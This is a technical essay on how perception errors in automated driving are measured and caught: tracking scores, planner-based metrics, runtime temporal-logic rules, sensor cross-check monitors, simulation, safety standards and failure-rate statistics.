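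Suppose a system locates one object perfectly in all 100 frames, but the track breaks after frame 50 and a new one begins. The only error is one identity switch, so MOTA is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. IDF1 pairs the object with only one of the two tracks, which leaves 50 true boxes and 50 tracked boxes unmatched, so IDF1 is (2 × 50) ÷ (2 × 50 + 50 + 50) = 0.50. DetA is 1 because every detection is correct, and AssA is 0.5 because each track covers half of the object's path, so HOTA is √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71.

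The same arithmetic gives the scores for other errors:

| What happens over 100 frames | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track breaks after frame 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Track breaks after frame 95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Object missed in the last 5 frames | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Track intact, but the predictor ignores past positions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a collision follows frame 100, the late break is more dangerous than the early one because, at ten frames a second, it leaves the predictor with half a second of history instead of five seconds. But IDF1 and HOTA both penalize the late break much less. As the last row shows, these scores measure only the tracker's output, so they could be perfect in a crash like the one in Tempe, where the software detected the pedestrian throughout.

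Luiten and colleagues suggest that association may matter less for driver assistance than finding every pedestrian and avoiding false alarms. That is plausible for a system that brakes only for what is already in front of the car. An ADS also has to predict who is about to enter its path, and Luiten and colleagues acknowledge that short-term prediction needs tracks that don't mix several objects.

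### What an average hides

A hypothetical test set of 150 recordings, each 20 seconds long with ten frames a second and 50 labelled objects in every frame, would contain 1.5 million true boxes. If the tracker lost a pedestrian for the two seconds before they stepped in front of the car, it would add 20 misses and one identity switch, and MOTA would fall by 0.0014 percentage points. Five hundred such failures would lower MOTA by only 0.7 percentage points.

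MOTA can also penalize two errors equally when their effects on driving are very different. It counts two identity switches when two parked cars exchange track numbers, and also when two pedestrians walking in opposite directions at 1.5 m/s do. The parked cars' exchange changes nothing for the planner, because both have a speed of zero. After the pedestrians' exchange, each track starts out with a velocity that is wrong by 3 m/s, so a two-second prediction is 6 metres off.

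Velocity errors may not lower a tracker's score. *MCTrack* (2024), which presents a widely used tracker, points out that the usual scores mainly measure whether a track is connected correctly, not whether its speed and acceleration are right. For example, the parked car's box in the first section grows from 4.5 to 5.5 metres when a pedestrian's points join it. The new box still overlaps the true one by 4.5 ÷ 5.5 = 82%, so it passes a typical 70% test and counts as a correct detection, even though the car now seems to be reversing.

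### Counting splits and merges directly

None of the three scores counts splits or merges as separate errors. A pedestrian merged into a car usually appears as a miss, and a lorry split in two as a false object, perhaps with a miss as well. Held and colleagues, working before the current generation of learned detectors, counted both errors directly. They matched each labelled object in KITTI with the segment that contained most of its points. They counted merges with the half-of-the-points test from the first section, and counted a split if the segment was missing even one of the object's points. The split test is very strict because even a small leftover piece becomes a false object for the tracker. The error rate is the sum of the two counts divided by the number of labelled objects.

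| Information used for segmentation | Errors within 15 m | Errors at all distances |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between points | 19.4% | 11.6% |
| Distance and earlier frames | 16.4% | 10.8% |
| Distance and object class | 15.4% | 10.8% |
| All three | 10.2% | 8.2% |

Within 15 metres, using earlier frames alone reduced the error rate by 3 percentage points and using class labels alone reduced it by 4, but using both reduced it by 9.2. A group of points that is ambiguous in one frame may be clear in another, and a class label helps to interpret the points in both frames.

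Nearby objects had the highest error rates, although the lidar measures them best. The split test may be part of the reason, since an object with 2,000 points has more chances to lose one than an object with 20. But a car will also reach these objects first. At KITTI's ten frames a second, an error rate of 10.2% would average about one error per second for each nearby object, though the errors are surely not evenly spread.

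The true merge rate was probably higher than these figures. Held and colleagues left out objects whose labelled boxes overlapped, because the boxes could not show which points belonged to which object. That would exclude a person leaning against a car, one of the most likely merges.

### Current benchmark results

The main leaderboards rank trackers by the general scores. nuScenes uses AMOTA, which averages MOTA over operating points such as different confidence thresholds. According to *RESOLVE* (2026), a dataset paper that uses the same score, this averaging makes the result depend less on the choice of threshold.

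*MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026) improves finished tracks by using later frames, mainly to produce training labels. Its comparison with MCTrack, a tracker that uses only past and present frames, gives a rough idea of current tracking performance. The nuScenes figure in the last column comes from the aggregator site Wizwand's *SOTA 3D Multi-Object Tracking benchmarks and papers with code*.

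| Benchmark and score | MCTrack | MotionSync | Highest listed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo test, MOTA | 73.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 (DetZero) |
| nuScenes validation, AMOTA | 74.0 | 75.2 | 77.1 (Fusion-Poly) |
| KITTI test, cars, HOTA | 80.8 | 82.9 | 83.0 (Offline-Poly) |

The MCTrack column is the most relevant to driving. MotionSync, DetZero and Offline-Poly work on complete recordings, so a car in traffic could not use them.

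On Waymo, MCTrack misses 18.0% of labelled objects, and these misses account for about two thirds of the MOTA points it loses. Many of the missed objects are presumably distant or mostly hidden. The ranking therefore depends more on the detector than on how well the tracker keeps identities. MOTA also ignores breaks in a track when the same track number returns after the gap, so Ahuja and colleagues say it understates the benefit of their refinement. On KITTI, where the results include these breaks, refinement cut them from 438 to 61, while HOTA rose by only 2.2 points.

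Trackers with similar HOTA scores can also differ widely in how many identity switches they make. In the comparison of vehicle tracking on Waymo data in *Polycepta* (2026), MCTrack made 811 switches and RobMOT made 501, or 38% fewer, but RobMOT's HOTA score was less than two points higher. Adding Polycepta, which compares how objects look in camera images, reduced the count to 444.

A result on one dataset is a weak guide to performance elsewhere. The detector CenterPoint reaches a mean average precision of 58% on nuScenes, but only 33% on TruckScenes, which includes rain, fog, snow and darkness, according to *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026). (Mean average precision summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right.)

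The frame rate can matter more than the choice of tracker. Ahuja and colleagues set a fixed limit, in metres, on how far an object could move sideways between frames. The limit suited KITTI's ten frames a second, but at nuScenes' two frames a second, an object at the same speed moves five times as far between frames, so the tracker rejected correct matches and lost 8.5 to 9.8 points of AMOTA. A limit that scaled with speed and frame interval recovered the loss, although the researchers did not run a controlled test of different frame rates on the same data.

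### What happens when detections stop

Tests of specific situations are more informative than a general score. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) compared seven trackers using identical detections from a robot moving among pedestrians on a university campus. The trackers' HOTA scores all lay between 24% and 30%. The paper then examined every gap in the detections that followed at least half a second of continuous detection, to check whether each tracker kept the right identity in roughly the right place.

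Pang and colleagues' SimpleTrack was still tracking the pedestrian in 45% of cases after one second without detections. The study's own tracker did so in 37% of cases, and the other five in less than 1%. A version given the pedestrians' true identities and movements did so in 87%. Much of the failure therefore comes from motion prediction and from rules about when to stop reporting a track.

Some trackers that stop reporting a hidden pedestrian can still restore the pedestrian's identity afterward. When pedestrians were hidden for half a second, the tracker Fast-Poly reported a valid position throughout in only 0.2% of cases, but it assigned the old identity to the returning pedestrian in 79%. IDF1 and HOTA give credit for the recovered identity, but it does not provide a planner with the pedestrian's position during that half second.

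Crowding caused smaller problems. When the distance to the nearest neighbour fell from 0.7–0.8 metres to 0.3–0.4 metres, the rate of broken or switched tracks over one second rose by 2 to 14 percentage points, depending on the tracker.

SimpleTrack's persistence also came with slow processing. On a small computer of the kind robots carry, it processed a median of 2.2 frames a second, while a typical lidar delivers ten. A tracker this slow has to skip frames, which lengthens the gaps that SimpleTrack is otherwise good at bridging. Leaderboard scores computed on stored data don't reflect this problem.

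These results come from one detector and one pedestrian dataset, so the percentages may not apply to a robotaxi. The method would still apply, and it could use gaps chosen to resemble those in real incidents.

### Scoring errors by their effect on the planner

In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed judging a detection error by how much it changes the car's plan. They trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. Given a map and the objects from the last two seconds, the planner estimates the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square at each moment over roughly the next four seconds.

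They run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and add up the differences over those future moments:

PKL = Σ D(p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects))

Here x is the car's position, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical.

For example, a planner that can only drive on or stop might assign these options probabilities of 90% and 10% when given the true objects. A false object on the pavement changes them to 88% and 12%, and D is 0.002. A false object in the lane changes them to 10% and 90%, and D is 0.9·ln 9 − 0.1·ln 9 = 1.76, almost 900 times as large. MOTA would count one false object in each case.

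Philion and colleagues tested this by removing five vehicles from each scene. The penalty rose when the missing vehicles were close or fast, but the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed, hardly changed. In the worst case they found for a leading detector, a false object just in front of the car made the lorry ahead seem to be moving backwards, and the planner predicted that the car would stop.

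People also judged which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous, using 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed. Of 730 responses, 79% matched PKL. This is good evidence that PKL is closer than NDS to ordinary intuition, but only in cases where the two metrics disagree, and the test used artificial errors and untrained judges. Some participants' comments also suggested they had not understood the task.

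PKL does not penalize identity errors alone, because its planner receives past objects as filled-in shapes on a map, without identity numbers. If a tracker swapped the identities of two correctly located pedestrians, the planner's input would be the same and the penalty would be zero.

Results also depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another score of this kind, warns that its scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. A score based on a planner that ignores pedestrians on the pavement would not penalise a detector for missing them. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that this would be wrong for a taxi, which has to find people there.

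Other proposals need no trained planner. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates each missed or false object by the evasive action it requires. For example, a car at 15 m/s that detects a stopped vehicle 45 metres ahead can stop by braking at 2.5 m/s². If it doesn't detect the vehicle until 20 metres, it must brake at 5.6 m/s². Engineers can compare these decelerations with what the brakes can deliver, which they can't do with a PKL of 1.76.

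*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) measures errors at the corners of an object's bounding box instead of its centre, because the corners determine how much room the car has to pass. It also leaves hidden objects out of the score, which makes the score risky for judging a tracker, because a tracker has to keep track of hidden objects such as a pedestrian behind a van.

### Which scores predict collisions

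Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared several scores with driving results in the CARLA simulator. They tested 16 lidar detectors in turn with the same tracker, planner and controls, driving 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic with each. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the number of collisions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

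| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with near objects weighted more | 0.96 |
| NDS | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.90 |
| Average precision, weighted by heading accuracy | 0.89 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.77 |
| Shift in the end point of the planned path | 0.65 |

The planner-based scores did worst, which counts against the idea behind PKL, but Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself. They measured how many metres the planned path moved. This could explain the poor result, because a metre towards a pedestrian is much worse than a metre of extra caution. A later study of planners, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), supports this explanation. It compared seven driving methods and found no correlation between their distance from a reference path and how well they drove in simulation.

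The differences in the table are also less certain than they look. With 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value between about 0.44 and 0.92. The 16 were eight designs, each at two stages of training, so they were not fully independent. Some were only half trained, and almost any sensible score separates a half-trained detector from a good one. The study doesn't show that average precision can also separate two good detectors, which is harder.

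Giving more weight to near objects made the metric better at predicting collisions but worse at predicting the overall driving score, which also rewards finishing the route. A developer therefore has to decide which of the two matters more. Such metrics are appealing because they are quick to calculate. This one took about four minutes, while driving the routes with one detector took three days.

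### Injecting errors into a driving system

Researchers can also start with the true objects, add known errors and observe what the car does. This works only if the errors are realistic. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) compared a motion planner's behaviour with simulated errors and with the output of a real perception system. Simulations with errors that depended on the scene measured the planner's collision rate more reliably than simulations that assumed perfect perception.

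Removing detections at random does not imitate real misses well. For their survey, Philion and colleagues removed each detection with a probability of 5%. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of ten in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion, so such a test would almost never produce the one-second gap that most trackers failed to handle on the campus recordings. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados instead removed blocks of up to two seconds and gave the remaining boxes errors in position, size and heading that persisted over several frames. They found that the differences between trackers, measured with HOTA, grew as the errors became more severe, but they did not count collisions.

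A test's collision rate also depends on which scenarios it includes. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) fed disturbed detections to a planner and measured both a collision rate, which covers only the scenarios in which the planner found a path, and a safe driving rate, which covers all of them. For example, if phantom objects block the planner in 40 of 100 scenarios and the car collides in 3 of the other 60, the collision rate is 5%, but the safe driving rate is only 57%.

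Short tests can also miss delayed effects. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) points out that a brief detection error can cause a tracking error that lasts after the detector has recovered.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of identity switches on collisions. Schreier and colleagues' system would have suited such a test because it calculated an object's speed from the last two positions in its track. At 20 frames a second, a switch between two pedestrians standing half a metre apart would make a stationary pedestrian appear to move at 10 m/s for one frame. The collision counts include any collisions these errors caused, but the researchers varied only the detector, so the share due to the tracker is unknown.

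## Testing and monitoring perception

The scores in the previous section depend on hand-drawn labels, which nobody can produce while a vehicle is driving in traffic. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that existing metrics do not show whether a whole perception system is safe.

A program can detect some errors without labels, because the perception software's output contradicts itself. For example, the software may report a pedestrian standing 15 metres ahead in one frame and nobody there a tenth of a second later, although a person can't disappear that quickly. The program can check recordings or run in a moving car. It will find no contradiction if the software never detected the pedestrian.

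### Rules about an object's class

The patent application *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fainekos, Amor and colleagues, 2020) describes a formal language for writing rules that perception software should satisfy. The language adds expressions for time, such as "always" and "in the next five frames", to ordinary logic. One rule requires that if the software classifies an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must still do so with a probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames. The rule needs no ground truth because it compares the software's output only with itself, as Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021) point out.

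Researchers ran a camera-based detector, SqueezeDet, on a KITTI recording of a cyclist. In frames 84 and 85, it reported a pedestrian instead, breaking the rule that it should keep reporting a cyclist. The effect of such an error depends on the rest of the software. Under Uber's history rule, the change would have erased the object's past movement. For a predictor that can tolerate the change, the researchers offer a relaxed rule that also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's position.

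In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) use the Tempe crash to motivate a broader rule that a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. Even with a full second for the class to settle, the classifications in the Tempe log violate this rule 4.2 seconds before impact, about two seconds before the car had to start braking.

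That assumes the pedestrian kept the same identity number. If the tracker created a new object at each change of class, as the NTSB's final report suggests, each object had a constant class and the rule would not have flagged an error. Catching that error requires a rule that checks for objects that disappear.

### From a sentence to a formula

Hekmatnejad and colleagues extended the language to cover space as well as time, so that it can express overlap and occlusion, and called the result Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. A simplified example is the rule that an object near the vehicle may not disappear unless it left the area or was hidden.

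1. The rule applies in every frame, written □ ("always"), and to every object a in the frame, written ∀a.
2. "Near" needs a number. Let near(a) mean that the object is within 30 metres and that the software's confidence in it is above 0.8.
3. "Vanish" means that no object in the next frame has the same identity number. With ○ for "in the next frame", this is ○ gone(a).
4. "Left the area" also needs a number. Let left(a) mean that the object was within 1 metre of the edge of the area that the sensors cover.
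5. Let hidden(a) mean that some other object's box overlaps the box of a.

With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "only if", the whole rule is

□ ∀a [ near(a) ∧ ○ gone(a) → left(a) ∨ hidden(a) ]

Suppose pedestrian 12 is detected 18 metres ahead in frame 40, with a confidence of 0.9, and is missing from frame 41. The pedestrian was far from the edge and 6 metres from the nearest other box, so neither exception applies and the program reports a violation. In a moving car, the program would compare the current frame with the previous one, because the next frame isn't available yet.

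The rule that Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested has the same structure, but it uses the borders of a camera image instead of a distance. It also counts an object as hidden if its last box overlaps another object's box in the next frame.

The rule's main weakness is its exception for hidden objects. When a pedestrian's points merge with a parked car, the two boxes were probably touching just before, so the disappearance counts as an occlusion. The lost track in the Cruise crash would probably have passed too, because the pedestrian was on the Nissan at the time. A stricter version could require the other object to be closer to the sensor than the one that disappeared. That would detect the error when a pedestrian merges with a car behind them, but not when they merge with a car in front.

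The rule also doesn't require the software to remember a hidden object. According to Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh, a specification has to define, among other things, how long the software should do so. For the cat under the Waymo car, a second or two would have been far too short.

### What the rules found in recordings

Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied their rule to the human labels in KITTI's 21 tracking sequences to check which objects the labellers had marked as "largely occluded". They found inconsistent labels in 17 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the program took less than two seconds to find three frames in which a car's label did not fit the others. Labels that researchers treat as ground truth can therefore be wrong. The result doesn't show how often a tracker loses objects, because the test covered labels rather than a tracker's output and counted any sequence with at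 least one inconsistency.

They also checked six consecutive frames of SqueezeDet's output against several rules. Object 2's label switched between cyclist and pedestrian four times in a fifth of a second, which broke the rule that an object's class should stay the same. But the identity numbers were also mixed up, so it's impossible to tell from this violation alone whether the classifier or the data association was at fault.

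The mixed-up identity numbers had the opposite effect on another rule, under which an object that leaves on the right of the image may only return from the right. The errors made the positions so inconsistent that the rule's conditions were never met, so the output passed. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that most of their rules assume correct identity numbers. They suggest instead matching objects that have overlapping boxes and the same class, which makes the formulas longer and slower to check.

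The more complex rules are slow to check. Checking the occlusion rule on 25 frames took 2.4 seconds with up to 20 objects per frame and 20 seconds with up to 40. The formula compares objects three at a time, so doubling their number multiplies the work by about eight. Simpler rules run fast enough for a moving car. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) checked two in the CARLA simulator, and each took less than 0.7 milliseconds per frame with ten objects. One required every high-confidence detection away from the image's edge to have existed in the previous frame. The other required an object's bounding boxes in successive frames to overlap by more than 30%.

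Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only computing time, but the rules' definitions suggest which errors they would catch. The first rule would detect a track that restarts after a loss, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The second would miss the merging of a pedestrian into a parked car described in the first section, because the car's old and new boxes overlap by far more than 30%. A limit on how fast a vehicle's length may change would catch that error, though it would also flag a parked car whose side is just coming into view.

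### Tracing a disagreement to its source

A rule about one list of objects can't detect an object that was never on it. A second sensor may have detected it, so another kind of monitor compares several lists. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built one for Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo produces separate lists from lidar, camera and radar, and then a fused list. The monitor compares these four lists in pairs, which makes six pairs, and runs three tests on each:

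- Do both lists contain the same number of objects?
- Are matched objects less than 2.5 metres apart?
- Do matched objects have the same class?

One failed test shows only that at least one of the two lists it compares is probably wrong. To find out which, the simplest version of the monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the results. Suppose the camera misses a pedestrian whom lidar and radar detect, and the fused list includes the pedestrian. The three comparisons that involve the camera fail, and the other three pass. A single fault in the camera's list explains all six results, so the monitor attributes the error to the camera.

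Now suppose that lidar and camera both miss the pedestrian, the fused list follows them, and only the radar is right. The three comparisons that involve the radar fail. The smallest explanation is that the radar has reported a phantom object, which is wrong and dangerous. Antonante and colleagues set out when such mistakes are impossible. If each test compares two outputs and always fails when exactly one of them is faulty, the number of faults k that the monitor can identify with certainty is at most

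k ≤ (N − 1) ÷ 2

where N is the number of possible faults. For four lists that might each miss an object, k is at most 1.5, which means one fault.

Comparison cannot detect an error that all the lists share. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that were trained on similar data and make the same mistake. Their tests also cover only the area that both sensors can see, within 5 metres of a drivable lane. The car's main camera had a 50° field of view, which is about 9 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, so it could not help check for a pedestrian approaching from the side.

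The table applies the rule against vanishing and the Apollo tests to the six kinds of error from the first section.

| Error | Rule against vanishing | Comparison of sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Misses it if the original number survives | Catches it if the lists differ in length |
| Merge | Usually accepts it as an occlusion | Catches it if only one sensor merges the objects |
| Identity switch | Misses it, because both numbers remain in use | Misses it, because no test compares identities |
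| Lost track | Catches it unless another object's box overlapped | Catches it if another sensor still has the object |
| Phantom object | Can flag it only when it disappears | Catches it if only one sensor reports it |
| History discarded | Catches it only if the object's number changes | Misses it, because no test compares histories |

Two errors can also cancel out in the count. If the camera misses a pedestrian but splits a lorry into two objects, its list still contains the right number of objects. The position test may then catch the problem, but it will report a misplaced object instead of a missing one.

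### False alarms and other limits of monitors

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitor in a simulator, in scenes designed to make Apollo's perception fail. In realistic scenarios, it detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident, and it usually took less than five milliseconds. Failure rates in deliberately difficult scenes can't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm on an ordinary drive.

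Their probabilistic version allows for unreliable tests. Each test has a chance of detecting a real fault and a chance of a false alarm for each of the two lists it compares. Suppose the chance of a false alarm is only 0.1%. The six tests that count objects give 12 opportunities for one, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a cycle is

1 − 0.999¹² = 1.2%

At ten cycles a second, that is about one every eight seconds, so the monitor has to combine all the results before it reports a fault. It can also compare successive moments, for example to check whether an obstacle has disappeared while still in the sensor's view. Antonante and colleagues report that this slightly improved the results. But a test that compares only two moments fails just once when an object vanishes, because after that the object is missing from both lists. The car has to store that alarm, or the warning will be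 lost at the next comparison.

Developers can estimate how many mistakes such a monitor makes from labelled examples, but they need a lot of them. Antonante and colleagues prove that, with a confidence of 1 − δ, the expected number of mistakes per example exceeds the measured average by at most

N · √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2m)

where m is the number of independent examples. Their system has 16 possible faults. To keep this margin down to a tenth of a mistake at 95% confidence, it would need about 47,000 examples, and these would have to resemble the conditions in which the car will drive. A simulator can supply the labels easily, but not the guarantee of resemblance.

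Hekmatnejad and colleagues object that a monitor of this type depends on a correct model of the system and its possible faults. Antonante and colleagues answer that engineers can identify faults with standard hazard analysis and add an "unknown" category for the rest. That category gives unlisted faults a place in the model, but the monitor can detect them only if it has a test that responds to them.

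Some newer monitors depend less on a full model of the system. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes one in which several different perception models vote on the objects in a zone around the vehicle. The zone changes with the vehicle's speed and direction. Voting works well if the models fail independently. For example, if each of three models misses a pedestrian 1% of the time, at least two miss the same one in only about 0.03% of cases. If they share a weakness, the figure could approach 1%. A vote can also overrule the only model that detected a pedestrian, so slowing down whenever the models disagree about a pedestrian would be safer.

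*TRIM* (2026) notes that extra sensors also cost money, and instead monitors the internal activity of a single lidar detector over time. A detector's confidence scores can't reveal a missed object, because a miss may leave no detection to score. Unusual activity inside the network might still show that something is wrong, but not necessarily where the missing object is.

A monitor can prevent a crash only if the car responds to it, and Antonante and colleagues leave the response to future work. One simple response is to brake for occupied space that the car is not tracking, as the Cruise car did, but it braked too late. More false alarms are acceptable if the monitor triggers gentle slowing rather than hard braking.

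### Replaying and varying an incident

Developers can also replay an incident. In the simplest form, they run the recorded sensor data through new software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. The recording contains the reflections, gaps and noise that caused the error, so replay is the most direct test of whether a segmentation or tracking fix works on that event.

A recorded drive becomes less useful for testing new software once that software would have acted differently. If the new software brakes at 3 m/s² where the recorded car held a constant speed, the car would be 1.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 6 metres behind after two. The recorded lidar points then show the scene from the wrong place. Replay can show that the software would have detected a pedestrian and started to brake, but developers need a simulation or a track test to find out what would have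 happened next.

A replay also tests only one case, and a fix might work only for that case. Varying the incident reduces this risk. Volvo, for example, simulated 20 variations of the Tempe pedestrian's walk. But the number of combinations grows quickly as more factors are varied. Ten values each for the pedestrian's speed and starting point, the car's speed, the light and the size of a nearby vehicle make 100,000 scenes.

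A formal rule can guide the search through many scenes. The logic that Fainekos and Amor describe can return a number as well as a pass or a fail. If a rule requires the detector's probability to always be above 0.6, and the detector gives 0.75, 0.66 and 0.62 in three frames, the margins are 0.15, 0.06 and 0.02. The score is the lowest margin, so the rule passes with 0.02. A search program can then change the scene to lower the score until it falls below zero and the rule fails. Hekmatnejad and colleagues had defined only pass or fail for their spatial version, so this kind of search could not use their occlusion rule directly. They suggest using the rule to search large sets of recordings for violations, then rebuilding those scenes in simulation.

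Replay and variation can expose any of the six errors, including an identity switch or a discarded history, because developers know what the software should have done. These methods rarely reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of. For example, a company that had never seen a pickup towed at a fixed angle would probably not have included one in its variations.

### Perception error models

A full simulation has to generate lidar points and camera images for the software to process. This takes so much computing power that it discourages tests in real time, according to *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The paper proposes replacing the sensors and the perception software with a perception error model, which adds realistic errors to the simulator's list of true objects before the planner receives it.

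In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) give a procedure for fitting such a model to data. They tried it with Apollo and the nuScenes dataset, then used the fitted models in a simulator to compare cars with a camera, a lidar or both. Their tests also revealed limitations in current evaluation metrics.

What the model assumes about time can matter more than its average error rate. If a detector misses an object in 5% of frames independently, as in the previous section's example, a gap of one second almost never happens. Now suppose that after each miss the chance of another is 80%, while the chance after a correct detection is about 1.05%. The detector still misses 5% of frames overall, but once a gap has started, the chance that it lasts at least ten frames is

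0.8⁹ = 13%

At ten frames a second, each object would disappear for a second or more about once every 75 seconds. A planner that passes a test with the first model could fail badly with the second. Fitting the second model requires closely spaced labels, but nuScenes labels are half a second apart, so they contain little information about shorter disappearances.

An error model can show how the planner handles splits, merges, phantoms or lost tracks if someone has measured these errors and added them to the model. It can't reveal a new kind of perception error, because the perception software doesn't run.

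### Whether a simulation matches the road

Critics have a strong argument that simulation can miss real perception errors. Antonante and colleagues call building a realistic simulator an open problem, in some respects harder than automated driving itself. Simulated lidar may omit the stray returns from wet paint or a chrome bumper that cause a real segmentation error, and a detector may behave differently on rendered images than on photographs. Cruise's simulations, for example, made its collision with the bus look extremely unlikely.

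Defenders of simulation can argue that it doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Developers can check a simulation by rebuilding recorded events and comparing the simulated errors with the real ones. They can also reproduce a failure found in simulation on a test track. In the Tempe case, Thatcham's track test supported Volvo's simulated result.

Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving that few remain. A simulated crash gives engineers something specific to check, but 100,000 simulated scenes may pass without a crash only because the simulator doesn't model what would cause one.

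### What the standards ask for

An older standard, ISO 26262, deals mainly with faults in electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a failed computer. Most of the errors in the crashes described above happened while everything worked as designed. Three newer documents cover such cases:

- **ISO 21448** deals with functions that are unsafe although nothing is broken. It asks developers to identify weaknesses in the design and the conditions that trigger them, and to reduce the risk from both known and unknown scenarios.
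- **ISO/PAS 8800**, from 2024, applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It asks developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, to show that the training and test data are suitable, and to keep checking performance after release.
- **UL 4600**, which Koopman and a colleague proposed, asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use.

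In the terms of ISO 21448, the weakness behind the Phoenix collisions was an assumption about how vehicles move, and the trigger was a pickup towed with its wheels turned. This scenario was unknown to Waymo until December 2023, and a company can't learn from the standard which unknown scenarios to look for.

Antonante and colleagues criticised ISO 21448 for assuming that a human supervises the vehicle. This criticism fits the 2019 preliminary version better than the 2022 edition, which covers all levels of automation. They describe UL 4600 as technology-neutral because it requires evidence of safety without prescribing how to produce it. This keeps the standard from becoming outdated. But none of the three documents sets a maximum rate of lost tracks or merges, so each company has to choose and justify its own limit.

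### From an error rate to a crash rate

A safety case can justify such a limit by following an error through to its consequences. For a lost pedestrian, a simple version is

crashes per mile = encounters per mile × chance of losing the track × chance that the loss matters × chance that the backup fails

Suppose a car meets one crossing pedestrian every 10 miles and loses the track in 1 of 10,000 such encounters. One loss in 10 comes at a dangerous moment, and the backup, such as braking for occupied space, fails in 1 of 20 of those cases:

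0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00000005

That is one crash in 20 million miles. If the company's target is one crash in 100 million miles, then by the same calculation the car can lose track of at most 1 pedestrian in 50,000.

The last factor is the easiest to get wrong, because the backup often uses the same sensors as the tracker. If the backup fails in half the cases where the tracker has failed, instead of 1 in 20, the crash rate rises tenfold, to one in 2 million miles. Cruise's collision detector relied on tracks that had already failed, which is a good reason for pessimism. A safety case that treats its safeguards as independent should include evidence that they are.

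### What zero failures can prove

Even a perfect test record leaves some uncertainty. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

If a tracker follows 1,000 pedestrians without losing one, the result shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. To support the limit of 1 in 50,000, it would have to follow 150,000 pedestrians without a loss. If it loses one of n pedestrians, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

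At one pedestrian every 10 miles, 150,000 encounters take 1.5 million miles of driving. Proving the crash target directly would take 300 million miles without such a crash, which is 200 times as far. The safety case needs less driving because it relies on assumed values for the other factors in the calculation, so if those values are wrong, 1.5 million miles may not be enough.

Antonante and colleagues consider it impractical to prove safety through mileage alone, because a statistically sound comparison with human drivers would take billions of miles. Waymo's tens of millions of driverless miles have since made such comparisons possible for common types of crash, but they are still too few to assess deaths or a rare tracking fault.

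The rule's most demanding requirement is that trials be independent. Consecutive frames show the same people in nearly the same positions, so they don't count as separate trials. If a car meets only 60 pedestrians in an hour of driving, the number of trials is closer to 60 than to the 36,000 frames recorded at ten frames a second. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 5%, whereas counting every frame would put it below 0.01%. Results from 60 pedestrians on one sunny street are also weak evidence of performance in rain or darkness.

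Miles driven before a software update tested a different version of the software. For perception, a company can partly solve this problem by running its stored recordings through the new version, which is much faster than driving the miles again. The 3/n rule then applies only to recordings that the developers did not use to build or correct that version, because success on an encounter they fixed the software to handle is not an independent trial.

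## Vehicles and robots trained end to end: what becomes of the object list

The rules and cross-checks in the previous section operate on a list of objects, which an end-to-end system may not produce. Engineers train such a system as a single network that turns sensor data into driving actions. The object list may be an internal stage, an optional output, or absent.

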